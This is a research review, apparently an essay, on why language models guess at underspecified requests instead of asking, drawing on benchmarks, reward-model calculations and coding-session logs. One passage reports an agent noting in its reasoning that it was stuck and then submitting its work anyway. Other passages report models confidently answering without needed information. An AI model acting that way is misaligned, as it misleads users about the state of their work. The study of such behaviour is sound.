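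| Test and model | Full information | Gaps, no questions allowed | Gaps, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75 | 6 | 49 |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 71 | 5 | 39 |
| HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 5 or less | 9.4 |
| HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5 or less | 5.3 |
| HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 5 or less | 1.3 |

The SWE-Clar models are newer, but the designs probably explain much of the difference. SWE-Clar sets aside a phase for questions and tells the agent to clarify the important details, so the agent doesn't have to decide to interrupt its work. HiL-Bench requires that decision several times, and an agent that misses even one gap fails the task. On the software tasks, agents asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps. If an agent has a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps, and these chances are independent, it will ask about all four in only

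0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 1.5%

of attempts. Even with an 80% chance for each gap, it would ask about all four only 41% of the time. A project with many unstated requirements can therefore fail even if the agent asks most of the right questions.

The best model in SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks, although it had helped write the tasks and tests. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the original request, agents described it incorrectly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, which resembles how the newer models handled the impossible beam.

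How early the agent asks also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a long task, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Human freelancers also seem to learn the requirements early. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients who added requirements after the initial request mentioned 69% of them, on average, in the first quarter of the conversation.

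### What real coding sessions show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, from 500,000 interactive sessions with real users, that Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which works directly on a programmer's files. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic, in an account of the study, gives the rates as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

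Not all of these stops exposed an assumption. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons and reported the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

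People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions presumably answered a question Claude Code should have asked.

Logs can't show how many needed questions went unasked. Suppose Claude Code asks a question in 164 of 1,000 turns. If 200 turns needed a question and every question it asked was useful, it missed 36. If 600 turns needed one and half of its questions were pointless, it missed 518. The logs show the same 16.4% rate in both cases. Experimenters can count the missed questions because they chose which details to remove from the requests, but nobody has a list of what a real user left out. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

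Results from independent logs are also less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, more often than it asked for clarification (about 3%). They also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude Code asked questions so much less often than Anthropic had reported. Part of the difference may be that their figure covers tasks of every difficulty, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical users.

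Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for unasked questions indirectly, through episodes where a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and got a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when a short question would have established that the developer wanted separate pages to click through. This method misses developers who quietly fixed the code themselves or never noticed the mistake.

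A silent decision isn't always a mistake, either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work and 30% of those about what to do. Many users were probably glad to leave at least the first kind to Claude, and would have found a question about each one tiresome.

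### Why a product may ask when a bare model does not

Claude Code is designed to encourage questions, which can explain why it asks them when the models in the experiments almost never do. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions and a mode for planning before it acts. The standard prompt in Ambig-SWE instructed agents to explore the code, reproduce the error, fix it and test the fix, but did not mention asking questions.

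The software around a model, including its tools and standing instructions, is called a *harness*, and changing it can change the model's behaviour considerably. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight frontier models repair tasks with obstacles that they could not remove without outside help. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show that it did, but 34% of runs continued until the budget ran out. This fell to 6.7% when the agents had a tool for requesting help. The tool seems to have worked much like the "flawed" status in the engineering problems, by giving the model an accepted way to report what it had found.

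But the HiL-Bench agents also had a tool for asking questions, and they missed most of the gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a procedure for finding questions whose answers would change a program's behaviour. With the same underlying model, this procedure found more of the necessary questions than the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses did. So an agent can miss important questions even in a harness designed for interaction.

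Whether an agent stops probably depends as much on what it lacks as on its harness. An agent without a password gets an error message and can't get the password by doing more work. Diagnostic results, credentials and approvals account for 44% of Claude Code's stops in Anthropic's data, and in many of those cases the agent could not properly continue without the user. But if a developer asks for pagination and the agent builds endless scrolling, it gets no error message.

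## Why do models answer first?

Researchers have suggested causes of premature answers at every stage, from the examples a model learns from to the text box where people type. They have tested some by retraining small models, but others are plausible arguments still untested by experiment.

### How the worse reply wins the vote

The reward model in preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each reply a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that raters prefer one reply to the other:

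P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose someone asks for "a cancellation policy for my dog-walking app". Of the people who would send this request, 60% mean a policy for owners who cancel and 40% mean one for walkers who cancel. Raters who split the same way compare two replies, a complete policy for owners and a question about which policy the user wants. The 60% choose the policy and the 40% choose the question. To match those votes, the scores must differ by

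r_guess − r_question = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Guessing scores higher than asking every time, so a model that maximises reward always guesses. It fails the 40% of users for whom the guess is wrong, although one clarifying question would have served everyone.

The vote can favor the reply that is worth less on average because each comparison records only which reply won, not how much each person gained or lost. If the right policy is worth 10 points to a user and answering a question takes away 1, guessing is worth 6 points on average and asking is worth 9.

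Developers usually limit how far a model maximises reward by penalising it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty's weight is called β. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of guessing by 1.5^(1/β). If the model starts out equally likely to guess or ask, a β of 1 makes it guess 60% of the time, just as the raters would. At a β of 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about 58-fold and the model asks less than 2% of the time.

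Majority voting also widens the gap. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes keeping only the majority's choice as standard practice. With five raters each, the guess would win 68% of comparisons instead of 60%, and its advantage would grow from 0.41 to 0.77.

Raters disagree about replies to underspecified requests. In two collections of preference data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% and 24% of pairs, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements they analysed. In one, the user had written only "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one reply described the server while the other displayed its command prompt. The gap between the scores that standard reward models gave the two replies was about as large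 when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Using the closeness of the scores to detect disagreement gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This shows that reward models lose information about divided opinion, but not that assistants guess as a result. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations and then on preference data, saving ten copies at even intervals in each phase. Each copy played the supporter in emotional-support conversations, replying at the points where a human supporter had spoken. They measured how closely its use of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements matched the human's at those points. Agreement fell for all three as preference training went on, with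 correlations between training progress and agreement ranging from −0.70 to −0.89.

Agreement can worsen without the model asking fewer questions. The model asked clarifying questions in 0.5% of its turns before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training harmed the model's timing than that it stopped the model from asking. Shaikh and colleagues also tested small Llama models trained on real human preferences, and found that direct preference optimisation reduced the use of all three by an average of 12%.

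Mistral's tendency to answer first may come from its preference data, which an AI rater produced. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. However, these figures include every kind of question, even "Would you like more examples?" at the end of an answer.

None of this isolates the effect of rating one reply at a time. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) say they "speculate" that this practice causes guessing, because raters who see only the next reply can't easily judge how useful a clarifying question is. They compared the practice with labels based on later turns, but the models in that comparison always asked a question, so the result mainly concerns the quality of the questions. Su and Cardie also attribute the habit of answering to reward, but they ran no training experiment.

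Preference training probably does even less to discourage detailed plans for products whose demand is untested. In the cancellation policy example, 40% of the raters can see that the guess is wrong for them, but no rater can see the failure of a launch plan for an app nobody wants, because it comes months later. For training to favor asking who has paid for a walk so far, raters would have to prefer that question to a polished nine-month plan on first impressions. This is conjecture, as the experiments above did not include such a comparison.

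### Examples that nearly always contain an answer

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example conversations, so a model that rarely sees an assistant ask a question should rarely ask one itself. Shaikh and colleagues used a collection called UltraChat for this stage, and only 11.8% of its samples contained any question from the assistant. Yet more training on UltraChat had no measurable effect on how well the model's questions matched a human's. Agreement was poor throughout, and every version of the model was trained on the same data, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect training on conversations with more questions would have had.

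*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and measures how often a model *abstains*, or withholds a definite answer. Saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem and asking for clarification all count. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

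The researchers ran this test on Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained more often on most kinds of unanswerable question after instruction tuning and preference training. But they abstained less often on questions that lacked necessary context, like the one about the dog, with a sharp drop during instruction tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included few incomplete requests, but they did not test this by retraining the models with more of them.

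In the Tülu results, abstention generally rose during preference training, which also complicates the case against that stage. The effect presumably depends on what the raters saw and rewarded. Preference data with many well-judged refusals could teach a model to decline an unanswerable question without teaching it to ask for a missing detail, such as a dog's weight.

There is better evidence that the mix of training examples can change whether a model answers first. In the maths experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model trained only on incomplete problems asked questions about every problem, while one trained on both complete and incomplete problems asked about most of the incomplete ones and few of the complete ones. A shortage of questions in instruction data may explain why commercial assistants answer first, but this is still conjecture, since their developers mostly keep that data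 private.

### No points for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any chance of being right is worth taking. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know." When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

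One analysis of ten influential evaluations found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four widely used tests of knowledge, common sense, code and maths. It also distinguishes two ways a test can affect models. Developers may train a model on the test's problems, in which case the scoring changes the model directly, or they may use the results to choose which version to release.

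Experiments provide strong evidence that scoring matters during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. "I don't know" scored −1 in one training run and 0 in the other. The results below are for one set of questions, which the model answered without documents to consult.

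| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Trained with "I don't know" scored −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Trained with "I don't know" scored 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The training method explains why a small change in scoring had such a large effect. For each question, the method samples a group of replies and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, it can never score above average. Its score equals the average when no reply in the group is right and falls below it when any reply is right, so training can only make it rarer. If "I don't know" gets a neutral score instead, it scores above average when the other replies are all wrong, and training reinforces it.

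*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) repeated this training with five different scores for "I don't know". At −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the score further made little difference. This is probably because the method divides the scores in each group by their spread. In a group without a right answer, scoring 0.1 above the wrong answers therefore has the same effect as scoring 1 above them.

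These experiments concern facts that a model lacks, not details that a user could supply. A neutral score of 0 for declining wouldn't stop the model from guessing in the cancellation policy example, because guessing would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. Training can reward a question only if it lets the user answer and then scores what the model does next. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives points only for a correct final result but lets the model question the user along the way, so a direct answer to an incomplete problem usually fails. Rewarding correct answers therefore need not discourage questions if training continues past the first reply.

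AI judges can penalise clarifying questions too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used an AI judge that gave scores out of 10 to replies to underspecified requests. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, compared with 8.48 for replies that covered several interpretations. Some of this gap may be fair, because a list of the actresses who have played Annie can serve a user better than a question about which film they mean. But an assistant can't practically write a launch plan for every kind of business. In WildBench, the researchers found six underspecified requests where one of the models had asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost in five of them.

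Whether public rankings influence which models developers release is harder to test. Companies are unlikely to ignore the scores they advertise, but no experiment here shows that those scores lead them to choose more presumptuous models.

### Practice at solving problems that have solutions

Problems used to train models in reasoning normally have answers, so the models get no practice at spotting problems that don't. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of this training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and they also abstained less in maths and science, the subjects they had been trained on. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

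Both models had learned to reason mainly by imitating other models' written solutions. The Tülu 3 models are a cleaner test of the effect of rewards. Their last training stage used reinforcement learning on maths problems and other checkable instructions, and abstention fell during that stage.

Letting models reason longer didn't do much to make them abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on what one reasoning model could write before answering from 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 4,096. The model solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

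Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the cause by training four small models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only a correct solution earned a point. After training, all four models declined unanswerable problems less often. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of the problems in one test before training and 8% afterwards.

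The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the models a point for declining those. Three of the models now declined between 79% and 85% of the unanswerable problems in the same test. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, declined only 4% and learned to decline after the share of unanswerable training problems was increased. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, but it fell by 10 points on one small test.

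This is the best evidence that ordinary reasoning training can make models less willing to say that information is missing. It also shows that reasoning at length isn't enough to cause the problem, because the retrained models still reasoned before they declined. In the three successful cases, the retrained models also declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but Shi and colleagues did not report how often the models declined answerable ones. Some of that improvement could therefore be a general readiness to say "I don't know".

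*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern in more models. It tested six pairs, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one, using a prompt that warned them information might be missing. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions. This alone doesn't show that reasoning training made abstention worse, because the gap would also widen if training improved only the answers. But the reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning, and often went on to give an answer.

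*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings when given robot instructions it should not have carried out. The setting changes how much the model reasons before it replies, without any new training. Extra reasoning can apparently give a model more chances to justify an interpretation.

Other results don't fit a simple rule that reasoning makes models ask fewer questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations and deducts points for unnecessary turns. A reasoning model, K2-Think V2, did badly because it took too many turns, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, was close to optimal. GPT-4.1 had almost never asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's experiment, so the same model can seem too reluctant to ask or well judged, depending on the test. Some recent models, presumably trained heavily for reasoning,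 rejected every impossible engineering problem.

### Vague requests and quick replies

Users contribute by leaving things out of their requests, and Jo and colleagues explain why that is hard to avoid. To write a good request, people have to put effort into working out what they want, what they are unsure about and what kind of help would be useful, and they tend to prefer quick progress to planning. Some also expect a fluent assistant to fill in the gaps, while others don't know what it can do and fall back on generic commands. People may also misread their own situation; for example, someone who is burnt out might ask for productivity tips.

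Jo and colleagues also blame the product's interface and pricing. A single text box encourages one-shot requests, and a flat subscription makes each extra message feel free, so users have little reason to think before typing. Their account draws on research into human behaviour, but they did not test whether a different interface or price would change how assistants respond. Flat subscriptions could also make clarifying questions more acceptable, because answering them feels free too, whereas a user with a limited number of messages might resent using one to answer. Adding search may also make clarifying questions rarer, as supplying Wikipedia passages did in Su and Cardie's experiment.

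There is less evidence than one might expect that assistants answer at once because people like it. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for six everyday decisions, with or without clarifying questions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied. These participants also saw the answer that followed, whereas a rater who compares single replies sees only the question and has to imagine the rest. The result therefore fits the idea that single-reply ratings undervalue questions, though the study didn't compare the two ways of rating.

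However, satisfaction is an imperfect guide. People who had answered questions spent less time checking the final reply and accepted more replies unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, the dog-walking business owner might be more likely to miss that a plan exceeded her budget if the assistant had asked her what her budget was.

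### Which experiment would separate the causes?

Training on ratings of single replies, examples full of answers or right-or-wrong scoring should each produce a model that detects missing information but answers anyway. Reasoning training should do the same, though the model may first mention the missing information in its written reasoning. Researchers can't separate these causes by observing finished assistants, because commercial models differ in their training data, ratings, scoring and developers' published rules all at once. They would need to train copies of one model and change one thing at a time.

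| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | Let raters see how the conversation ends, and count how many users each reply serves | Raters, requests and candidate replies |
| Few questions in the instruction data | Replace some answers to incomplete requests with questions | Requests and amount of training |
| No credit for asking | Let the user answer, then score the final result | Problems and points for a correct result |
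| Reasoning before the reply | Train with and without written reasoning | Problems and scoring |
| Users and products | Ask people about their goal before they reach the text box | The model |

Letting raters see the ending would not be enough without the new way of counting, because the 60% who wanted a policy for owners would still get it sooner from the guess and could outvote everyone else. Each comparison would also need to include both complete and incomplete requests, or a model that asks about everything would appear best.

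The last row of the table would test why requests are vague, not why models answer them. Most of the experiments on missing details gave the models a fixed request, with no impatient user or inviting text box, and the models still tended to answer.

The training stages may also depend on one another. Suppose instruction tuning leaves a model that asks a question in only 1% of its replies. If raters compare pairs of these replies, only about 2% of the pairs will contain a question, so even raters who value questions will have few chances to reward one. Changing the ratings alone might therefore do little. Adding questions to the instruction-tuning examples alone might also do little if later training removes the habit. Researchers would have to test the two changes separately and together to detect this.

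## When should an assistant ask, and how can a test tell?

An assistant that never asks will often solve the wrong problem, and one that always asks will waste people's time. A short calculation shows where to draw the line. Suppose the assistant's likeliest reading of a request is right with probability p. A wrong answer costs the user L, and a question that settles the matter costs c. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average, so the assistant should ask when

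(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the woman with six employed dog walkers needs 10 minutes to read a plan for the wrong kind of app and explain the mistake, but only 1 minute to answer a question. If the assistant is 70% sure that she wants a marketplace, guessing takes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes of her time on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, guessing takes 0.5 minutes on average, so it should go ahead. If it is 90% sure, guessing and asking take the same time on average.

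The rule works only if p is realistic. An assistant that is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure will guess and lose 3 minutes on average. Asking would have taken 1 minute, so the mistake wastes 2. The opposite mistake, being 70% sure when it should be 95% sure, wastes only half a minute. With these figures, overconfidence wastes four times as much time as excessive caution. Su and Cardie's results suggest that models are poor judges of which questions are ambiguous.

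### Errors nobody notices, and questions nobody can answer

The 10-minute loss assumes that the user spots the mistake. *FinInteract*, a test built from company filings, has an example where they might not. Asked for Meta Platforms' operating income, an assistant could answer $46.75 billion, for the whole company, or $62.87 billion, for the segment that contains its apps. Both figures are in the filing, so checking the source would seem to confirm either one. Suppose an analyst notices the wrong figure nine times out of ten and loses 10 minutes, but otherwise builds a report on it and loses ten hours. Then

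L = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 69 minutes

and the assistant should ask unless it is about 99% sure.

Irreversible actions raise L further. If the assistant is about to email two hundred clients that text bookings end on Friday, and a mistake would mean 20 hours of apologies for the business owner, a 1% chance of error is an average loss of 12 minutes, compared with one minute to ask a question.

Sometimes the user can't answer. If a question settles the matter only with probability q, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess, it should ask when

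q(1 − p)L > c

At p = 0.7, the question is worth asking only if the user has better than a one-in-three chance of settling it. When the question is whether dog owners want the app, q is close to zero, because the founder can only repeat a belief. Higher stakes don't make that question worth asking, but they do make an outside test of demand more valuable, as with the £50,000 product.

### Other ways to handle the doubt

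*Overcoming RLHF* (2024) compares five replies a chatbot could give to a user who wants to know whether their outfit suits an event. It could refuse, say yes, list every factor from fabric to colour, fire off questions about the user's height and favourite colour, or ask what they are wearing and what the dress code is. These replies differ in how much mental effort they demand and how useful the final answer is. A question about the user's favourite colour takes effort to answer but would hardly change the advice. Vague requests are common. In a sample of 600 real requests from the OpenAssistant dataset, more than 23% were severely underspecified.

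The table below compares the main options for the dog-walking business. The minutes are invented, but they show what each option depends on.

| Response | Minutes lost if the guess is right | Minutes lost if it is wrong | Average at p = 0.7 | Average at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| State the assumption, then answer | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
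| Answer for both readings | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Take a small first step | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Stating the assumption looks best only because the calculation assumes the owner will read "I'm assuming this is a marketplace" and stop there. If she skips that line half the time, the average time lost at p = 0.7 rises from 0.7 to 1.9 minutes, and asking is better. Readers could similarly miss the corrections that some models buried in their answers to the impossible engineering problems.

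Answering for every reading rarely suits plans, because three unsettled yes-or-no details would require eight of them.

A small first step, such as a sketch of one booking screen, can be more useful than the table shows. A user who can't judge an assumption in the abstract may see at once that a screen is wrong. A small first step also helps a user who hasn't settled on a goal.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

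OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses similar reasoning but gives no numbers. In the October 2025 version, a model given an unclear request should provide "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When it acts on a user's behalf and the user's goals are unclear, it should be cautious and minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

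In one example, a user wants the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists its plan, including a three-night hotel stay and a $4,000 budget, states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before booking anything.

A list like this can be worth checking even when no single item is worth asking about. Suppose a trip depends on ten independent details, the assistant is 95% sure of each, and the user loses 10 minutes if any of them is wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the user loses about 4 minutes on average if the assistant guesses. Asking about one detail would reduce that loss by only about 0.3 minutes. But if the user can check the whole list in one minute, they save about 3 minutes overall.

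In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, which makes a mistake less harmful but no less likely. OpenAI also warns that too many confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically, which in the rule means that each needless question lowers q for the next one.

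These rules describe the behaviour OpenAI wants, which it acknowledges its released models don't fully match yet. The rules also mostly concern what the user means. OpenAI gives drafting a business plan as an example of a task where an assistant has to fill in missing details because confirming every step would often be impractical. That is sensible for details, but it gives little guidance on whether the business should exist. The plan may rest on an unsupported premise, such as that owners in Leeds will book strangers through an app. OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, and the August update may help with this because, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

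Forethought, an outside group, suggests stronger rules for advice in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*. Its draft text for a developer's rulebook would have an assistant often ask about the user's situation before advising them. Forethought also recognises that an assistant could become annoying.

### Who pays when the assistant guesses

A rule that minimises the average loss can leave the same people with wrong answers every time. If 95% of the people who ask for a dog-walking app want a marketplace, an assistant that follows the rule never asks which kind of app they want, and a woman who wants one for her own employees always gets the wrong plan.

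Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this problem with a mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but departs from the group's taste on each preference with some fixed probability, the noise rate. The assistant can ask about k of the preferences and must guess the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's score is

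U = n − k − B

which is simply the number of correct guesses. A question therefore pays off only if the answer improves the guesses about everything else.

Suppose a traveller has ten choices between an expensive activity and a cheap one, the two groups are the same size, and the noise rate is 10%. Without asking a question, the assistant gets 5 choices right on average. After one question, it can assume that the other nine match the answer. Two preferences of the same user match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so it gets 9 × 0.82 = 7.4 right. A second question lowers the score to 6.6, because it leaves one fewer choice to guess and adds little information. At a noise rate of 40%, even one question lowers the score, from 5 to 4.7.

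Now suppose that 90% of travellers are big spenders and 10% are on a tight budget, with the noise rate back at 10%.

| Travellers | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Big spenders (90%) | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Budget travellers (10%) | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Average | 8.2 | 7.4 |

The average score is higher when the assistant doesn't ask a question, so an assistant that maximises the average plans an expensive holiday for everyone. Asking one question would lower the big spenders' scores by 1.6 points and raise the budget travellers' scores by 6.4.

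Park and colleagues then give more weight to users with low scores. At first this can make it worthwhile to ask more questions, but with enough weight on the worst-off users, the best number of questions falls back to zero. This happens because any combination of preferences is possible when there is some noise, so a user may disagree with every guess and score zero however many questions the assistant asks.

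They also tried the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting 0.3 points per question instead of 1. Asking four questions gave the best average score. With a strong enough aversion to inequality, the best policy was to ask about all ten kinds, which gives everyone a score of 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7.

In their model, Park and colleagues assume that the assistant knows how common each taste is, that questions burden everyone equally, and that users know their own preferences. They acknowledge the first two as simplifications. The third is more plausible for sushi preferences than for business goals. Even so, their result is a good reason to doubt any test that reports only an average, because such a test could reward an assistant for ignoring unusual users.

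### From spotting ambiguity to scoring a conversation

Early tests checked whether a model could recognise an ambiguous question or pick a sensible clarifying question from several. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2026) is more demanding. According to *FinInteract*, it tests whether a model can ask the minimal question that a reasoning problem requires. If the snowball problem left out the melting rate, for example, the model would need to ask how fast the snowballs melt. A question about how well the sister throws would not count, even if it sounded natural.

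Besides choosing the right question, the assistant has to decide whether to ask at all, use the reply, and stop once it has what it needs. *One More Turn, Less Regret* introduces RegretBench, a test that scores all of these together. Each item has a list of possible readings and the details that distinguish them. For "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", the distinguishing detail might be the country. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words, and a program matches each one to a detail on the list. A simulated user replies according to a hidden reading.

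The model's reward for a conversation is

reward = (1 for the right reading, otherwise 0) − cost of the assistant's words − penalties

where the penalties are for things such as irrelevant questions or asking again after the matter is settled. *Regret* is how much less reward the model earns than a reference planner, a program that works from the same list of readings and possible questions. Dividing by the most that asking could have gained gives a figure that is comparable between items:

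normalised regret = (planner's reward − model's reward) ÷ (planner's reward − reward of the best immediate answer)

Suppose there are two equally likely forts. An immediate answer scores 0.5 on average, the planner scores 0.95, and a model that asks a rambling question scores 0.8. The model's normalised regret is its shortfall from the planner divided by the immediate answer's shortfall, which is 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 0.33. A regret of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than answering immediately, and anything above 1 means it does worse than that.

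The results below are for factual questions with a cooperative simulated user.

| Model | Found the right reading | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

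GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right reading equally often, but Scout's extra questions offset almost all of what it gained by asking. An accuracy score alone would not have shown this. K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* overstates GPT-4.1's result by calling its reward nearly optimal, since a normalised regret of 0.58 means that it captured less than half of the available benefit. K2-Think's very poor score is mostly due to length. It lost 4.58 points per conversation for the words it used, while a right answer earns only 1. A user who didn't mind the wait might rate it differently, so the ranking depends heavily on how much the test penalises each word.

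Asking questions helped less when users were less helpful. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions instead of 1.1, and its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00, meaning it did no better than if it had answered at once. Three models also did a shopping task, which is closer to business advice than trivia is. They had to work out which product the user wanted, and their normalised regrets were 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01, so none gained much from asking.

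### Asking and then wasting the reply

The rule for asking assumes that the assistant will use what it learns. *FinInteract* tests this with 173 questions about company accounts, 120 in Chinese and 53 in English. Each question has a default reading that a non-expert might assume and an intended reading that only a simulated user can confirm. The model can look up a passage containing the figures for both readings and ask the user yes-or-no questions. The results are the percentages of answers that match the intended reading.

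| Model | Search only | Search and questions | Intended reading supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 4.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8 | 28.9 | 91.9 |

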